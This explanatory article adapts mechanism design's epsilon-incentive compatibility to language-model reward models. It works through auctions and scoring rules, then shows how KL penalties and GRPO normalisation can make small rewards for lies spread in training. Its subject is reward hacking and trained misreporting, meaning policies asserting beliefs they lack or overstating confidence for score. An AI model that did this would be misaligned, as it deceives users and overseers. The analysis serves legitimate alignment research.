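# Approximate incentive compatibility: measuring how much a learned reward pays for misreporting

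## What does it mean for a reward to be approximately incentive compatible?

Approximate incentive compatibility comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to reach decisions when each participant has information the others can't see. A set of rules is incentive compatible if telling the truth earns every participant at least as much as any lie would. It is ε-incentive compatible if no lie earns a participant more than ε (epsilon) above what the truth would earn. Economists developed the idea for auctions, votes and the assignment of school places. The definition also fits the training of language models, where a numerical reward stands in for money and a false answer may score higher than a true one.

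### A piano for sale

The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) gives the example of Erika, who owns a piano that Peter might buy. Each knows only their own value for the piano. They agree to announce their values simultaneously. If Peter announces a higher value than Erika, he buys the piano at the price halfway between the two announced values.

This rule is a mechanism, which means it turns the participants' messages into an outcome. Erika's true value for the piano is her type, the private information she holds. The figure she announces is her report. Her utility is her gain from the sale, which is the price minus her true value for the piano, or zero if there is no sale.

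Erika can expect to gain more by overstating her value than by reporting it truthfully. Suppose the piano is worth €400 to her, and all she knows about Peter is that his value is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €1,000 and that he will announce it truthfully. If she announces €400, a sale happens 60% of the time at an average price of €550, so she expects to gain 0.6 × 150 = €90. If she announces €600, a sale happens only 40% of the time, but the average price rises to €700, so she expects to gain 0.4 × 300 = €120, the most she can expect from any announcement. The €30 difference is her misreporting gain, which is the utility of the best untruthful report minus the utility of the truthful one.

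The gain depends on her type. A seller who values the piano at x euros gains (1,000 − x)²/12,000 euros, which is largest, at about €83, when the piano is worthless to her. Peter's gain is symmetric, with the same maximum. So the halfway rule is not incentive compatible, but under these assumptions it is ε-incentive compatible with ε of about €83. Besides shifting money between the two parties, lying prevents some trades that would benefit both. According to the Nobel Prize summary, in the best equilibrium with simple bidding strategies, they trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least a quarter of the range, which is €250 here.

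Other rules pass the exact test. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does. Bidding less than the item is worth to her can therefore only make her miss a purchase she wanted, and bidding more can only make her win at a price above what it is worth to her.

In symbols, write U(θ, θ′) for the expected utility of a participant whose type is θ and who reports θ′. Then

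gain(θ) = max over θ′ of U(θ, θ′) − U(θ, θ),

and the mechanism is ε-incentive compatible if gain(θ) ≤ ε for every participant and every type. If the maximum includes the truthful report itself, as it usually does, the gain cannot fall below zero, and exact incentive compatibility is the case ε = 0. This is essentially the definition that Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, use, with the letter γ in place of ε and with the other participants reporting truthfully. Other versions average the gain over types or let the liar know everyone else's report.

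### Where the relaxation came from

Leonid Hurwicz described mechanisms as games of messages in 1960 and introduced the exact notion of incentive compatibility in 1972. Game theorists meanwhile had a looser idea of equilibrium, the ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, applied it to firms that are content to get close to their best responses.

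Mechanism designers had also started to loosen the truth-telling requirement by then. In their survey *Approximate Strategyproofness*, Lubin and Parkes (2012) trace the ε version to a 1976 paper by Roberts and Postlewaite on competitive markets, where, under some continuity assumptions, a single trader's gain from lying shrinks as the number of traders grows. "Strategyproof" is the strong form of incentive compatible, in which the truth is a best report whatever the others say.

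In *Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation*, Schummer (1999) set out to design rules that cap how much anyone can gain by misreporting. He assumed that people with little to gain from manipulation will not bother, because finding a profitable lie takes information and effort, or because they would feel guilty. This assumption about people does not automatically apply to a model under optimisation. He also showed that relaxing the exact requirement even slightly can change which rules are possible. When two people with simple linear preferences exchange two goods, the only efficient and fully strategyproof rules give everything to one of them. Any tolerance, however small, permits a wider set of rules, which are still lopsided but less extreme.

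In auctions the relaxation had a more practical cause, which was computing time. Kothari, Parkes and Suri (2002), in *Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions*, started from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, whose payments give each bidder a profit equal to the total value of the chosen allocation minus an amount that the bidder's own report cannot affect. Every bidder therefore wants that total to be as large as possible, and honest bids are the way to get there, provided the auctioneer finds the best allocation. Finding it exactly can take too long. Kothari and colleagues settled for an allocation worth at least V/(1 + ε), where V is the value of the best one. Now a bidder can sometimes profit from a false bid that happens to steer the approximate computation to the true optimum. The most that this can add is

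V − V/(1 + ε) = εV/(1 + ε),

or about 9% of the total value when ε is 0.1. An error in the machinery creates a reason to lie, and the size of the error caps what the lie can earn.

ε-incentive compatibility, as defined above, limits how much an agent can gain by lying, however often the chance arises. Schummer, and Kothari and colleagues, use the same kind of measure. In *An Approximate Truthful Mechanism for Combinatorial Auctions with Single Parameter Agents*, Archer, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) instead use ε for the probability that a truthful bid is not the best one in their randomised auction. An auction in which lying brings a very large gain in one draw out of a thousand does well on their measure but may do very badly on one that limits the size of the gain.

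### From bidders to language models

None of these papers is about language models, but their terms can be applied to them. The reporter is the policy, which is the model in training, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. Its type is what it believes or has observed, such as the odds it gives to an event or whether the tests it ran on some code passed. Its report is the answer it writes, and its utility is the score that answer receives. A misreport is an answer that conflicts with what the policy believes, whether or not the answer is correct, so a policy that states a mistaken belief it holds has reported truthfully.

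The score usually comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on judgements of answers. Typically, people (or another model) compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The network assigns each answer a number, and training adjusts the numbers so that the differences between them predict these choices. Conventionally, a gap of 1 means a predicted chance of about 73% that raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developers then train the policy to produce answers with high scores. But raters cannot check everything, and if confident, well-organised answers tend to win comparisons whether or not they are right, the network will learn to score confidence and organisation highly. It also has to extrapolate to many kinds of answer that no rater ever saw. In either case, an untruthful answer can score higher than the truthful one.

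An argument similar to the one about approximate auctions limits how much an untruthful answer can gain from such errors. Suppose the truthful answer always came first or tied for first under some ideal score, and the learned score always stayed within δ of that ideal. Then an untruthful answer could outscore the truthful one by at most 2δ, with up to δ from overrating the untruthful answer and up to δ from underrating the truthful one. But training keeps the error small only on average, over answers like those in the comparison data. It doesn't bound the error over all possible answers, and a search for high scores will tend to find answers where the error is large and positive.

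In an auction, a bidder's utility depends on both her bid and what the item is worth to her, whereas a standard reward model computes its score from the prompt and the answer alone. If one policy believes the answer to a question is A, another believes it is B, and "A" scores higher, the second policy gains by asserting something it does not believe. The reward is incentive compatible for both policies only if the two answers tie. To make the truthful answer strictly better for each policy, the reward must depend on something connected with the facts, so that the score a policy can expect varies with its belief. The clearest case is forecasting, where the reward can depend on an outcome that becomes known later.

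### A forecaster with the wrong reward

A forecaster thinks that it will rain tomorrow with probability p and reports a probability q. The reward is the probability that the report gave to whatever then happens: q if it rains, 1 − q if it stays dry. This looks reasonable, since it pays more to forecasts that put more weight on the right outcome. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected reward is

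pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q.

The expected reward is linear in q. When p is above 1/2, it increases with q, so the best report is q = 1, or complete certainty. With p = 0.7, the truthful report earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while reporting 1 earns 0.70, so the misreporting gain is 0.12.

For any p from 1/2 to 1, truth earns p² + (1 − p)² and certainty earns p, so the gain is

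p − p² − (1 − p)² = (2p − 1)(1 − p).

| Belief p | Truth earns | Reporting 1 earns | Misreporting gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.520 | 0.600 | 0.080 |
| 0.70 | 0.580 | 0.700 | 0.120 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.125 |
| 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.900 | 0.080 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The derivative of the gain is 3 − 4p, so the gain peaks at p = 3/4, where it equals 1/8. Beliefs below 1/2 are symmetric, with 0 as the best report. The smallest ε for which this linear score is ε-incentive compatible is therefore 1/8. The gain is zero at both ends of the table because a forecaster who is already certain cannot exaggerate further, and one at 50% expects the same reward from every report.

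A small change to the formula removes the problem. The Brier score, in the form where higher is better, is minus the squared error of the forecast: −(1 − q)² if it rains and −q² if it does not. Its expected value is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so every misreport lowers the expected score by the square of its distance from the belief. At p = 0.7, the expected score is −0.21 for a truthful report and −0.30 for a report of 1. The misreporting gain is therefore zero for every p. A score whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its actual belief is called a proper scoring rule, and it is exactly incentive compatible for probability forecasts.

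### Why a number says more than a yes or no

A mixture of nine parts Brier score to one part linear score is not proper. A forecaster who believes 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.722, for a gain of roughly 0.0004. The largest gain over all beliefs, ε, is 1/440, or about 0.0023. A yes-or-no test would group this mixture with the pure linear score, whose ε is 55 times larger and which rewards a forecaster at 0.7 for claiming certainty.

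Mechanism designers have the same difficulty, since most mechanisms used in practice are not incentive compatible, as Balcan and colleagues point out. Shortly before they wrote, several large exchanges for display advertising had moved to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays what she bid. According to Lubin and Parkes, the uniform-price auctions in which the US Treasury sells its debt, where all winners pay the same price, are not strategyproof either. They note that a mechanism fails to be strategyproof if even one participant can gain a small benefit from misreporting on one occasion. They think yes-or-no indicators, such as a count of the situations in which somebody could profit from lying, are probably too crude to guide design, although they grant that such counts have helped to explain some of the mechanisms found in practice.

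A yes-or-no test has the advantage of needing no units, whereas ε depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies ε by ten, but leaves the incentives unchanged. For this reason, Schummer measured gains in amounts of goods rather than utility. Kothari and colleagues stated gains as a share of the total value at stake, and Balcan and colleagues fixed the range of utilities at −1 to 1. An ε for a reward model also needs a reference scale, such as the gap in score between a good answer and a poor one.

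Measuring the largest gain from misreporting against a scale is useful because we nearly always know in advance that a learned reward will fail the exact test. A reward model scores an astronomical number of possible answers, and it fails if even one untruthful answer scores higher than the truthful one on a single prompt. It would be surprising if any large network passed, so the open question for a given reward model is how much higher the best lie scores than the truth.

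## Which misreports count, and is the gain a maximum or an average?

The gain from the best lie over the truth depends on what the liar knows when choosing it and which lies the comparison allows. Under the halfway rule, Erika can gain €83 by lying about her piano if she knows only the range of Peter's values. Suppose instead that the piano is worthless to her and she knows Peter is about to announce €1,000. She can announce €999 and sell for almost €1,000, instead of the €500 she would get by telling the truth. Her gain under the same rule is nearly €500, about six times as much.

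### Four versions of ε

Write u(θ, θ′, s) for the utility of a reporter of type θ who reports θ′, where s stands for everything else that affects her utility, such as the other bids. The gain from one particular lie in one particular situation is

g(θ, θ′, s) = u(θ, θ′, s) − u(θ, θ, s).

In the ex post version, the reporter knows s before she chooses her report, and ε has to cover the worst case:

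ex post = max over θ, s and θ′ of g(θ, θ′, s).

In the interim version, she knows her own type but only the probabilities of s. This is the definition from the piano example:

interim = max over θ and θ′ of E[g(θ, θ′, s) | θ].

In the ex ante version, she doesn't yet know her own type, and has to settle on a rule for turning types into reports. The best rule picks the best report for each type, so the result is the average of the interim gains:

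ex ante = E over θ of ( max over θ′ of E[g(θ, θ′, s) | θ] ).

The fourth version dates from 2014. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, use it to train neural networks that run auctions. They call it expected ex post regret ("regret" being the auction literature's word for the misreporting gain). The liar again knows s, but ε is now an average over situations:

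expected ex post = E over θ and s of ( max over θ′ of g(θ, θ′, s) ).

The gain in each situation is never negative, so the average can be zero only if situations with a profitable lie have probability zero. Dütting and colleagues can therefore treat an average of zero as equivalent to exact incentive compatibility, provided that every combination of valuations can occur. A small positive average is much less informative, because 0.01 could mean a gain of 0.01 in every situation, or a gain of 1 in one situation out of a hundred and none in the rest.

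### One auction, four answers

Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have independent values, uniform on [0, 1], and the rival bids her true value w. A bidder with value v who bids b earns v − b if b > w and nothing otherwise. If she bids truthfully, she earns zero even when she wins, because she pays her full value. Her gain from any other bid is therefore whatever that bid earns.

In the ex post case, a bidder who knows w bids just above it whenever w < v and makes a profit of almost v − w. With v = 1 and w = 0, that profit approaches 1.

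At the interim stage, a bidder knows only her own value v. If she bids b, she wins with probability b, so her expected payoff is b(v − b). Her best bid is v/2, which earns v²/4 in expectation. The maximum of v²/4 over v is 1/4.

In the *expected ex post* case, the bidder knows w and keeps v − w when that is positive. Averaging over w for a given v gives ∫₀ᵛ (v − w) dw = v²/2, and averaging this over v gives 1/6.

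*Ex ante*, the best rule is to bid half the value, whatever it is. This rule earns the average of v²/4, which is 1/12.

So the claim that this auction is 0.1-incentive compatible is true ex ante and false in the other three versions. The ex post figure is always at least as large as the other three, and the ex ante figure is at most as large, because a maximum is at least as large as an average and knowing more never reduces a bidder's best gain from misreporting. Either the interim or the expected ex post figure can be the larger of the two. Balcan and colleagues estimate the interim and ex ante versions from samples. They leave out the ex post version because it is a worst case that doesn't depend on the distribution the samples come from.

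### What the policy knows about its grader

For a language model, s is whatever affects the score but is hidden from the policy. It might be which of several graders will mark the answer, whether anyone will run the code, or how a forecast event turns out.

When a single frozen reward model computes its score from the prompt and the answer, nothing that affects the score is hidden, so the four versions reduce to two. Ex post and interim both give the maximum gain over combinations of prompt and belief, and the other two both give the average. The maximum and the average can differ greatly if a few prompts account for most of the gain.

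The distinction between interim and ex post gain matters again when the grader is hidden. Suppose the developers pick one of ten graders at random for each answer. Every grader scores the truthful answer 0.5, one falsehood 1, and all other falsehoods 0. The falsehood that scores 1 is different for each grader. If the policy can't tell which grader it faces, each of these ten falsehoods has an expected score of 0.1, so the truth is best and the interim gain is zero. If the policy can recognise the grader from the wording of the prompt, it gains 0.5 every time. The expected ex post gain is therefore 0.5, which is larger than the interim gain, whereas in the auction it was smaller.

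A developer who relies on the interim figure assumes that the policy has no such cue. Training against just one of the ten graders would remove the protection even without a cue. The updates make high-scoring answers more likely, so if the policy ever tries the falsehood that this grader rewards, it can learn to give it, as a policy that knew the grader would have done from the start.

Always using an ex post version for safety would be a mistake, though, because it can show a large gain even when the reward is exactly incentive compatible. The Brier score is exactly incentive compatible for a forecaster who knows only her own belief p that it will rain, but the ex post gain is computed with the weather known. If p is close to 0 and it rains anyway, the truthful forecast scores about −1 and a forecast of 1 would have scored 0, so the ex post gain approaches 1. If beliefs are calibrated, the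 average gain from knowing the outcome for a given p is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). If they are also uniform on [0, 1], the overall average is 1/6.

| Version | What the reporter knows | First-price auction | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | Own type and s; worst case | 1 | 1 |
| Expected ex post | Own type and s; average case | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Interim | Own type; worst case | 1/4 | 0 |
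| Ex ante | Only the probabilities of types | 1/12 | 0 |

Neither ex post figure distinguishes a proper scoring rule from a first-price auction. A forecaster who could see tomorrow's weather would no longer believe p, but the ex post calculation still treats p as her truthful report. In the auction, by contrast, seeing the rival's bid doesn't change what the item is worth to the bidder. The ex post versions are therefore appropriate when the hidden facts are about the grader, and the interim version is appropriate when they are about the world that the answer is supposed to describe.

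### Bounds on a ratio

All four versions state the gain as an amount. For some scores a ratio is more natural, and forecasting again supplies the example. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts 70%, and likewise for every other figure. A calibration measure turns departures from this into a penalty. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, call a measure (α, β)-truthful if

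expected penalty of the truth ≤ α × (lowest achievable expected penalty) + β.

Setting α = 1 and β = ε gives the additive bound. The factor α is useful here because these penalties can grow with the number of forecasts T, so a fixed ε that seems large enough for a week of forecasts may be far too small for a decade.

Haghtalab and colleagues give an example of a lie that lowers a forecaster's penalty. Days come in threes: a coin flip between rain and dry, then a day that is certain to be dry, then one that is certain to be wet. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. It won't rain on exactly half of the coin-flip days, so under most common measures her penalty is of order √T over T days. A dishonest forecaster also says 50% for the coin flip. If it rains, she says 50% again for the next day, which she knows will be dry. If it stays dry, she says 50% for the third day, which she knows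 will be wet. Each wet day among her 50% forecasts is then matched by a dry one, so her penalty is zero.

No value of α helps here, because α times zero is zero. Haghtalab and colleagues instead changed the measure to score a random subset of the days, so the forecaster can no longer tell which past misses she needs to cancel. They prove that the penalty for truthful forecasts is then at most a constant times the best strategy's penalty, and that the constant does not depend on T.

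Sometimes even this relaxation is unnecessary. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, study the simpler case where all the forecasts are made before any outcome is known. They split the forecasts at a random cut-off and square the total error on each side. The expected penalty is a squared bias, which is zero for truthful forecasts, plus a variance that no forecast can affect. The Brier score's expected penalty breaks down in much the same way, but it stays large even for a perfect forecaster of coin flips, whereas this measure's penalty shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

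A ratio stays the same when the units change, but it needs a meaningful zero. A standard reward model doesn't have one, because its training fixes only the differences between scores. If the truth scores 2 and a lie scores 3, the ratio is 1.5. Adding 10 to every score changes no comparison but lowers the ratio to about 1.08. For reward models, an additive ε, reported relative to a reference gap between scores, is the safer choice.

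### For whom, and in how large a crowd?

Mennle and Seuken (2014), in *Partial Strategyproofness*, ask which participants have no reason to lie. They study the assignment of things like school places, where people submit rankings and no money changes hands. In one example, three people compete for three objects under the Probabilistic Serial mechanism. If one of them ranks honestly, she gets her first choice with probability 3/4 and her last with probability 1/4. If she swaps her top two choices, her chances become 1/2 for her true first choice, 1/3 for her true second and 1/6 for her last.

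Let the first choice be worth 1 to her, the second x and the last 0. Honesty earns 3/4 and the swap earns 1/2 + x/3, so lying helps her only if x is above 3/4, and it gains her less than 1/12. An ε would record the 1/12, whereas Mennle and Seuken record the threshold of 3/4. They call a mechanism r-partially strategyproof if honesty is a best report for everyone who, counting her least favourite choice as 0, values each choice at no more than r times any choice she prefers to it. This gives people usable advice ("if you clearly prefer your first choice, say so"), and any positive r also implies some ε. The counterpart for a reward model would be a description of the prompts or degrees of confidence at which no false answer scores higher than the truth, which could be more useful to a developer than a single figure covering all cases.

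Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, study markets where any one participant has little influence. Suppose identical units are sold at a single market-clearing price, with two units available per bidder, and one bidder knows that every rival will ask for exactly two units at $100. If she asks for only one, a unit goes unsold and the price drops to zero. This works however many bidders there are, so the ex post ε never shrinks, but it requires unrealistically precise knowledge of the rivals' reports. Azevedo and Budish require only that, in a large enough market, honesty be within ε of the best report when the rivals' reports are independent draws from some distribution in which every report is possible. The auction meets this condition because the chance of changing the price this way vanishes as the market grows.

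An auction in which winners pay their own bids fails the same test, because anyone willing to pay well above the clearing price gains by bidding just over it, however many rivals there are. This test also fits the evidence better than exact strategyproofness does. The mechanisms that Azevedo and Budish found to have caused serious trouble in large real markets all fail their test, while several that pass it are not exactly strategyproof.

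Little of this reassurance applies to a reward model. A large market removes the gain from moving the price. Answers cannot change how a frozen reward model scores, so any reward it gives for a lie will be just as large on the millionth answer as on the first.

### Which lies compete against the truth

Every formula above takes a maximum over θ′, which so far could be any report. In practice, someone has to choose the deviation set, the untruthful reports that are compared with the truthful one. Shrinking this set can lower ε but never raise it. If bidders in the first-price auction may shade their bids by at most 0.1, the interim figure falls from 0.25 to 0.09, although the auction's rules haven't changed.

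In assignment problems, a guarantee against a narrow set of misreports sometimes implies a weaker guarantee against all of them. *Local Sufficiency for Partial Strategyproofness* (2020) considers lies that only swap two neighbouring choices in a ranking. A mechanism that is r-partially strategyproof against these swaps is r²-partially strategyproof against every possible lie, so a local guarantee of 3/4 becomes a general one of 9/16. No such rule holds for text, because a reward model's score can jump between one wording and the next. Even if no one-word change to the truthful answer raises the score by more than ε, a two-word change could raise it by any amount.

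The closest thing to an ε guarantee in work on language models also covers only a restricted set of misreports. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) considers web pages that compete for inclusion in a model-written summary. The reporters are the pages' authors, and the language model is part of the mechanism. The system breaks a draft summary into separate claims and checks whether each page supports or contradicts them. It then scores each page by how much more it agrees with the other pages than would be expected by chance, and includes the pages that score above a threshold.

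A known weakness of schemes like this is that authors may do well by all saying the same thing without checking any facts. Jiang and colleagues therefore prove ε-informed truthfulness, which means that checking the facts and reporting them honestly earns within ε of the best alternative, and strictly more than any strategy that ignores the evidence.

The "best alternative" here is chosen only from pages that misreport at least a share φ of their claims. Jiang and colleagues argue that smaller amounts of misreporting are indistinguishable from noise in the system. That may be true statistically, but if φ is 5%, the guarantee does not cover a page with ninety-nine honest claims and one dishonest claim that sells its product.

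Widening the set is expensive. For their proof to apply, the number of claims has to be at least

(9 / 2g²) × ln(2v/ε),

where v is the value of being included and g is φ times factors whose product, under their definitions, cannot exceed 1/2. Take ε to be 1% of v. In the most favourable case, with φ = 1/2, the formula asks for about 380 claims. With φ = 0.1 it asks for at least 9,500. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and the scheme may well behave with far fewer. In a simulation, the score of a truthful page fell steadily as it reversed a growing share of its stances. But reversing stances wholesale is only one way to lie, and probably not the one a careful liar would choose.

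The deviation set for a reward model could naturally be all strings, false answers that read like normal prose, or false answers among a thousand samples from the policy. The highest scores in these sets can be far apart. In an invented example, the truthful answer to a prompt scores 2.0, while the highest score is 9.0 in the first set, for a jumble of symbols and stray words, 3.5 in the second, and 2.3 in the third.

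The gain over all strings is 7.0. No narrower set can have a larger gain, so a small value here would have ruled out a large gain from misreporting. A large value is harder to interpret. The jumble asserts nothing, so it can't conflict with what the policy believes and therefore isn't a misreport. It shows that the reward is exploitable, but not that lying raises the reward.

The gain over fluent false answers is 1.5. This measure is closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether a reward encourages dishonesty. But it depends on a judgement of what counts as fluent and false, so two teams could report different values of ε for the same reward model without either making a mistake.

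The gain is 0.3 over answers the policy can produce, meaning those that turn up in a thousand samples. The definition needs a cut-off like this because a language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every string. An answer with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.1% chance of turning up. The 0.3 figure applies to the current policy. As training makes rare answers more common, the 3.5 answer may start to turn up too.

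## Does a small gain mean that a trained model will report truthfully?

Schummer tolerates small gains because finding a lie takes effort and telling it causes guilt. Both reasons have rough counterparts in the training of a language model. Training can only reinforce a lie that the policy produces, and a small gain is hard to detect. If scores vary by about 1 from answer to answer, showing that one kind of answer scores 0.01 higher on average than another takes tens of thousands of samples. Developers also tend to start from a model that already answers honestly most of the time, and they may add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting distribution. A lie shouldn't spread far if its gain is smaller than the added penalty.

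This argument has some merit, but ε limits only the gain from the best lie. It doesn't measure how far that lie is from the truth or how often a trained model will tell it.

### A small gain can buy a large distortion

Take a forecaster who believes that it will rain with probability p, reports q, and receives the Brier score. Suppose the raters like confidence, so the reward also includes a bonus of λq. The expected reward is

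−(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + λq.

Its slope in q is −2(q − p) + λ, which is zero at q = p + λ/2. Moving there from the truth costs the forecaster λ²/4 in Brier score and brings in λ²/2 of extra bonus, so the gain is λ²/4. With λ = 0.2, a forecaster who believes 60% does best by saying 70%, and gains 0.01. (A belief above 90% leaves less room to exaggerate, and the gain is smaller.)

The gain is the square of the shift, so a small gain can come with a large shift. A gain of 0.01 is only 1% of the Brier score's range, but it corresponds to a shift of 10 percentage points, such as forecasting 90% for events that happen 80% of the time. To keep the shift below one percentage point, the gain would have to be below 0.0001.

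The errors of a learned reward are unlikely to be as tidy as a linear bonus, but a similar limit holds whatever their shape. Write S(q) for the expected Brier score of a forecaster with belief p, and suppose the expected reward R(q) is within η of S(q) at every report q. Let q* be the best report under R. Then

S(q*) ≥ R(q*) − η ≥ R(p) − η ≥ S(p) − 2η.

The outer steps use the closeness of R and S, and the middle one holds because q* is at least as good as p under R. Since the Brier score drops by exactly (q* − p)² between p and q*, it follows that (q* − p)² ≤ 2η, so the best report lies within √(2η) of the belief. The earlier argument about errors in a learned score caps the gain at 2η. Here the cap is lower, because a distant report loses Brier score:

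R(q*) − R(p) ≤ S(q*) − S(p) + 2η = 2η − (q* − p)².

If η is 0.005, the gain is at most 0.01 and the best report is within 0.1 of the belief. If η is 0.125, the best report can be half the scale away, so a forecaster who believes 50% could do best by reporting certainty. The linear bonus shifts the best report much less than this bound allows. With λ = 0.2, the bonus changes the reward by at most 0.1, after subtracting a constant that doesn't affect incentives. The bound would then allow a shift of 0.45, but the actual shift is 0.1. The worst case is a spike, where the reward overrates a single report by η and underrates all the others by η. A spike can move the best report almost √(2η) from the belief, and the usual training of a reward model doesn't rule spikes out.

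The last inequality also limits the sum of the gain and the squared distance to 2η. A spike at nearly the maximum distance from the truth therefore yields almost no gain, so a tiny measured gain does not prove that the best report is close to the truth.

The curvature of the Brier score keeps the report near the belief, because large misreports lower the expected score a lot. Without curvature, a small gain does not limit the distance between the report and the belief. Suppose the reward is 0.001q regardless of the weather. The gain from misreporting is 0.001 × (1 − p), so ε is 0.001, yet the best report is 1 for every belief. Shrinking the linear score by a factor of a thousand would also leave the best report at an extreme. In general, if the honest part of the reward is k times the Brier score, the limit on the distance becomes √(2η/k), which grows as k shrinks. A reward that is the same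 for every report has ε = 0, but it gives a forecaster no reason to report truthfully.

Even with good curvature, training may stop before the policy reaches the highest-scoring report. In the example with λ = 0.2, every report from p to p + 0.2 scores within 0.01 of the maximum. A policy that scores in this range could therefore report truthfully or exaggerate by as much as 0.2, twice the amount that maximizes reward. A small ε means that the truthful report scores close to the maximum, but many other reports may too.

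Most answers are discrete choices rather than points on a scale. A coding assistant can write that the tests passed or that they failed, and there is no slightly false report that a small gain could encourage. For answers like these, the useful measure is how often the trained policy gives each one.

### What a KL penalty does to the odds of a lie

With a KL penalty of strength β, training aims for the highest value of the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability π(y) divided by its starting probability π₀(y). *Learning When to Think* (2026) has a short derivation of the optimum. Differentiate with respect to π(y), add a constant c to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the result to zero:

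r(y) − β(log π(y) − log π₀(y) + 1) + c = 0.

Solving for π(y) shows that each answer's new probability is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Dividing the lie's probability by the truth's removes the unknown constant:

odds of the lie after training = odds before × exp(gain/β),

where the gain is this lie's reward minus the truth's. The exponential form is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) finds it in statistical physics and in control theory from the 2000s, and notes that work on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

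Suppose that before training the policy lies once for every 99 times it tells the truth. With β = 0.1, a gain of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a lie by e, or about 2.7, and the share of lies rises from 1% to 2.7%. A gain of 0.5 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, and the share rises to 60%.

| Gain from the lie | Share of lies, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
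| 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 60% | nearly 100% |

So the hopeful argument works under a KL penalty if the gain is small compared with β. Any gain has some effect, but one well below β leaves the policy about as honest as it was at the start. The size of the gain alone is therefore not enough to predict the outcome, and a gain of 0.1 that does little harm in one column is disastrous in the next.

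The starting odds matter less than one might expect, because the formula multiplies them by an exponential function of the difference in reward. Suppose a truthful answer starts with a probability of 50% and a lie starts at one in a million. With β = 0.1, the lie becomes more likely than the truthful answer if its reward is more than about 1.3 higher. This result holds at the theoretical optimum, which real training only approximates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that nobody can find the exact maximiser by listing all possible responses, so the policy samples some, receives their rewards and updates step by step. It may therefore never sample the one-in-a-million lie.

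*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations of GRPO, a popular training method for reasoning models, set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty. As β approaches zero, the multiplier exp(gain/β) grows without limit for any positive gain. Without the penalty, the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, even if it scores only 0.001 more than the truthful one.

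### How GRPO can discard the size of the gain

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, and advantages further from zero have a stronger effect.

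Suppose that the truth scores a, the lie scores a + g, and a share s of the answers in the group are lies. The mean is a + sg and the standard deviation is g√(s(1 − s)), so the lie's advantage is

(1 − s)g / (g√(s(1 − s))) = √((1 − s)/s),

and the truth's is −√(s/(1 − s)). The gain g has cancelled. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves the same formulas for rewards of 0 and 1, and since stretching or shifting the scale changes nothing, they hold for any two values. In a group with one lie and seven truthful answers, the lie's advantage is about 2.65 and each truthful answer's is about −0.38, whether the lie scores 0.01 more or 10 more. (Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator, so a gain no bigger than that constant does count for less.)

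A KL penalty may not restore the protection. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation σ can be read as replacing the penalty strength β with βσ. With two reward values, the exponent in the odds formula then becomes

g / (βg√(s(1 − s))) = 1 / (β√(s(1 − s))),

which is never less than 2/β. With β = 0.1, this would multiply the odds of the lie by at least e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, however small the gain. The calculation assumes that the penalty is a separate term, outside the division. If developers subtract the penalty from each reward before they normalise, the division rescales both together and the balance between them survives.

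The size of the gain matters again when a group contains a third reward value. Suppose one of the eight answers is gibberish and scores 0, six are truthful and score 1, and one is a lie that scores 1.01. The gibberish accounts for nearly all of the spread in rewards, and the lie's advantage exceeds the truth's by only 0.03. Replacing the gibberish with another truthful answer raises that difference to 3.0. A bad answer therefore shrinks the effect of a small gain. As training removes bad answers, the same gain of 0.01 becomes a hundred times more influential.

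*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a similar effect in language-model agents whose reward included a small extra term for predictions. In groups where every attempt failed at the main task, this term could be the main difference between attempts. Normalisation then cancelled the coefficient meant to keep the term small, producing advantages of 5 to 9 in size. Normalisation can also change where training ends up. In an experiment in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), where a diversity bonus kept two answers in use, normalisation moved the predicted balance between them by up to 0.19. Trained models with nine billion parameters came within 0.01 of the prediction.

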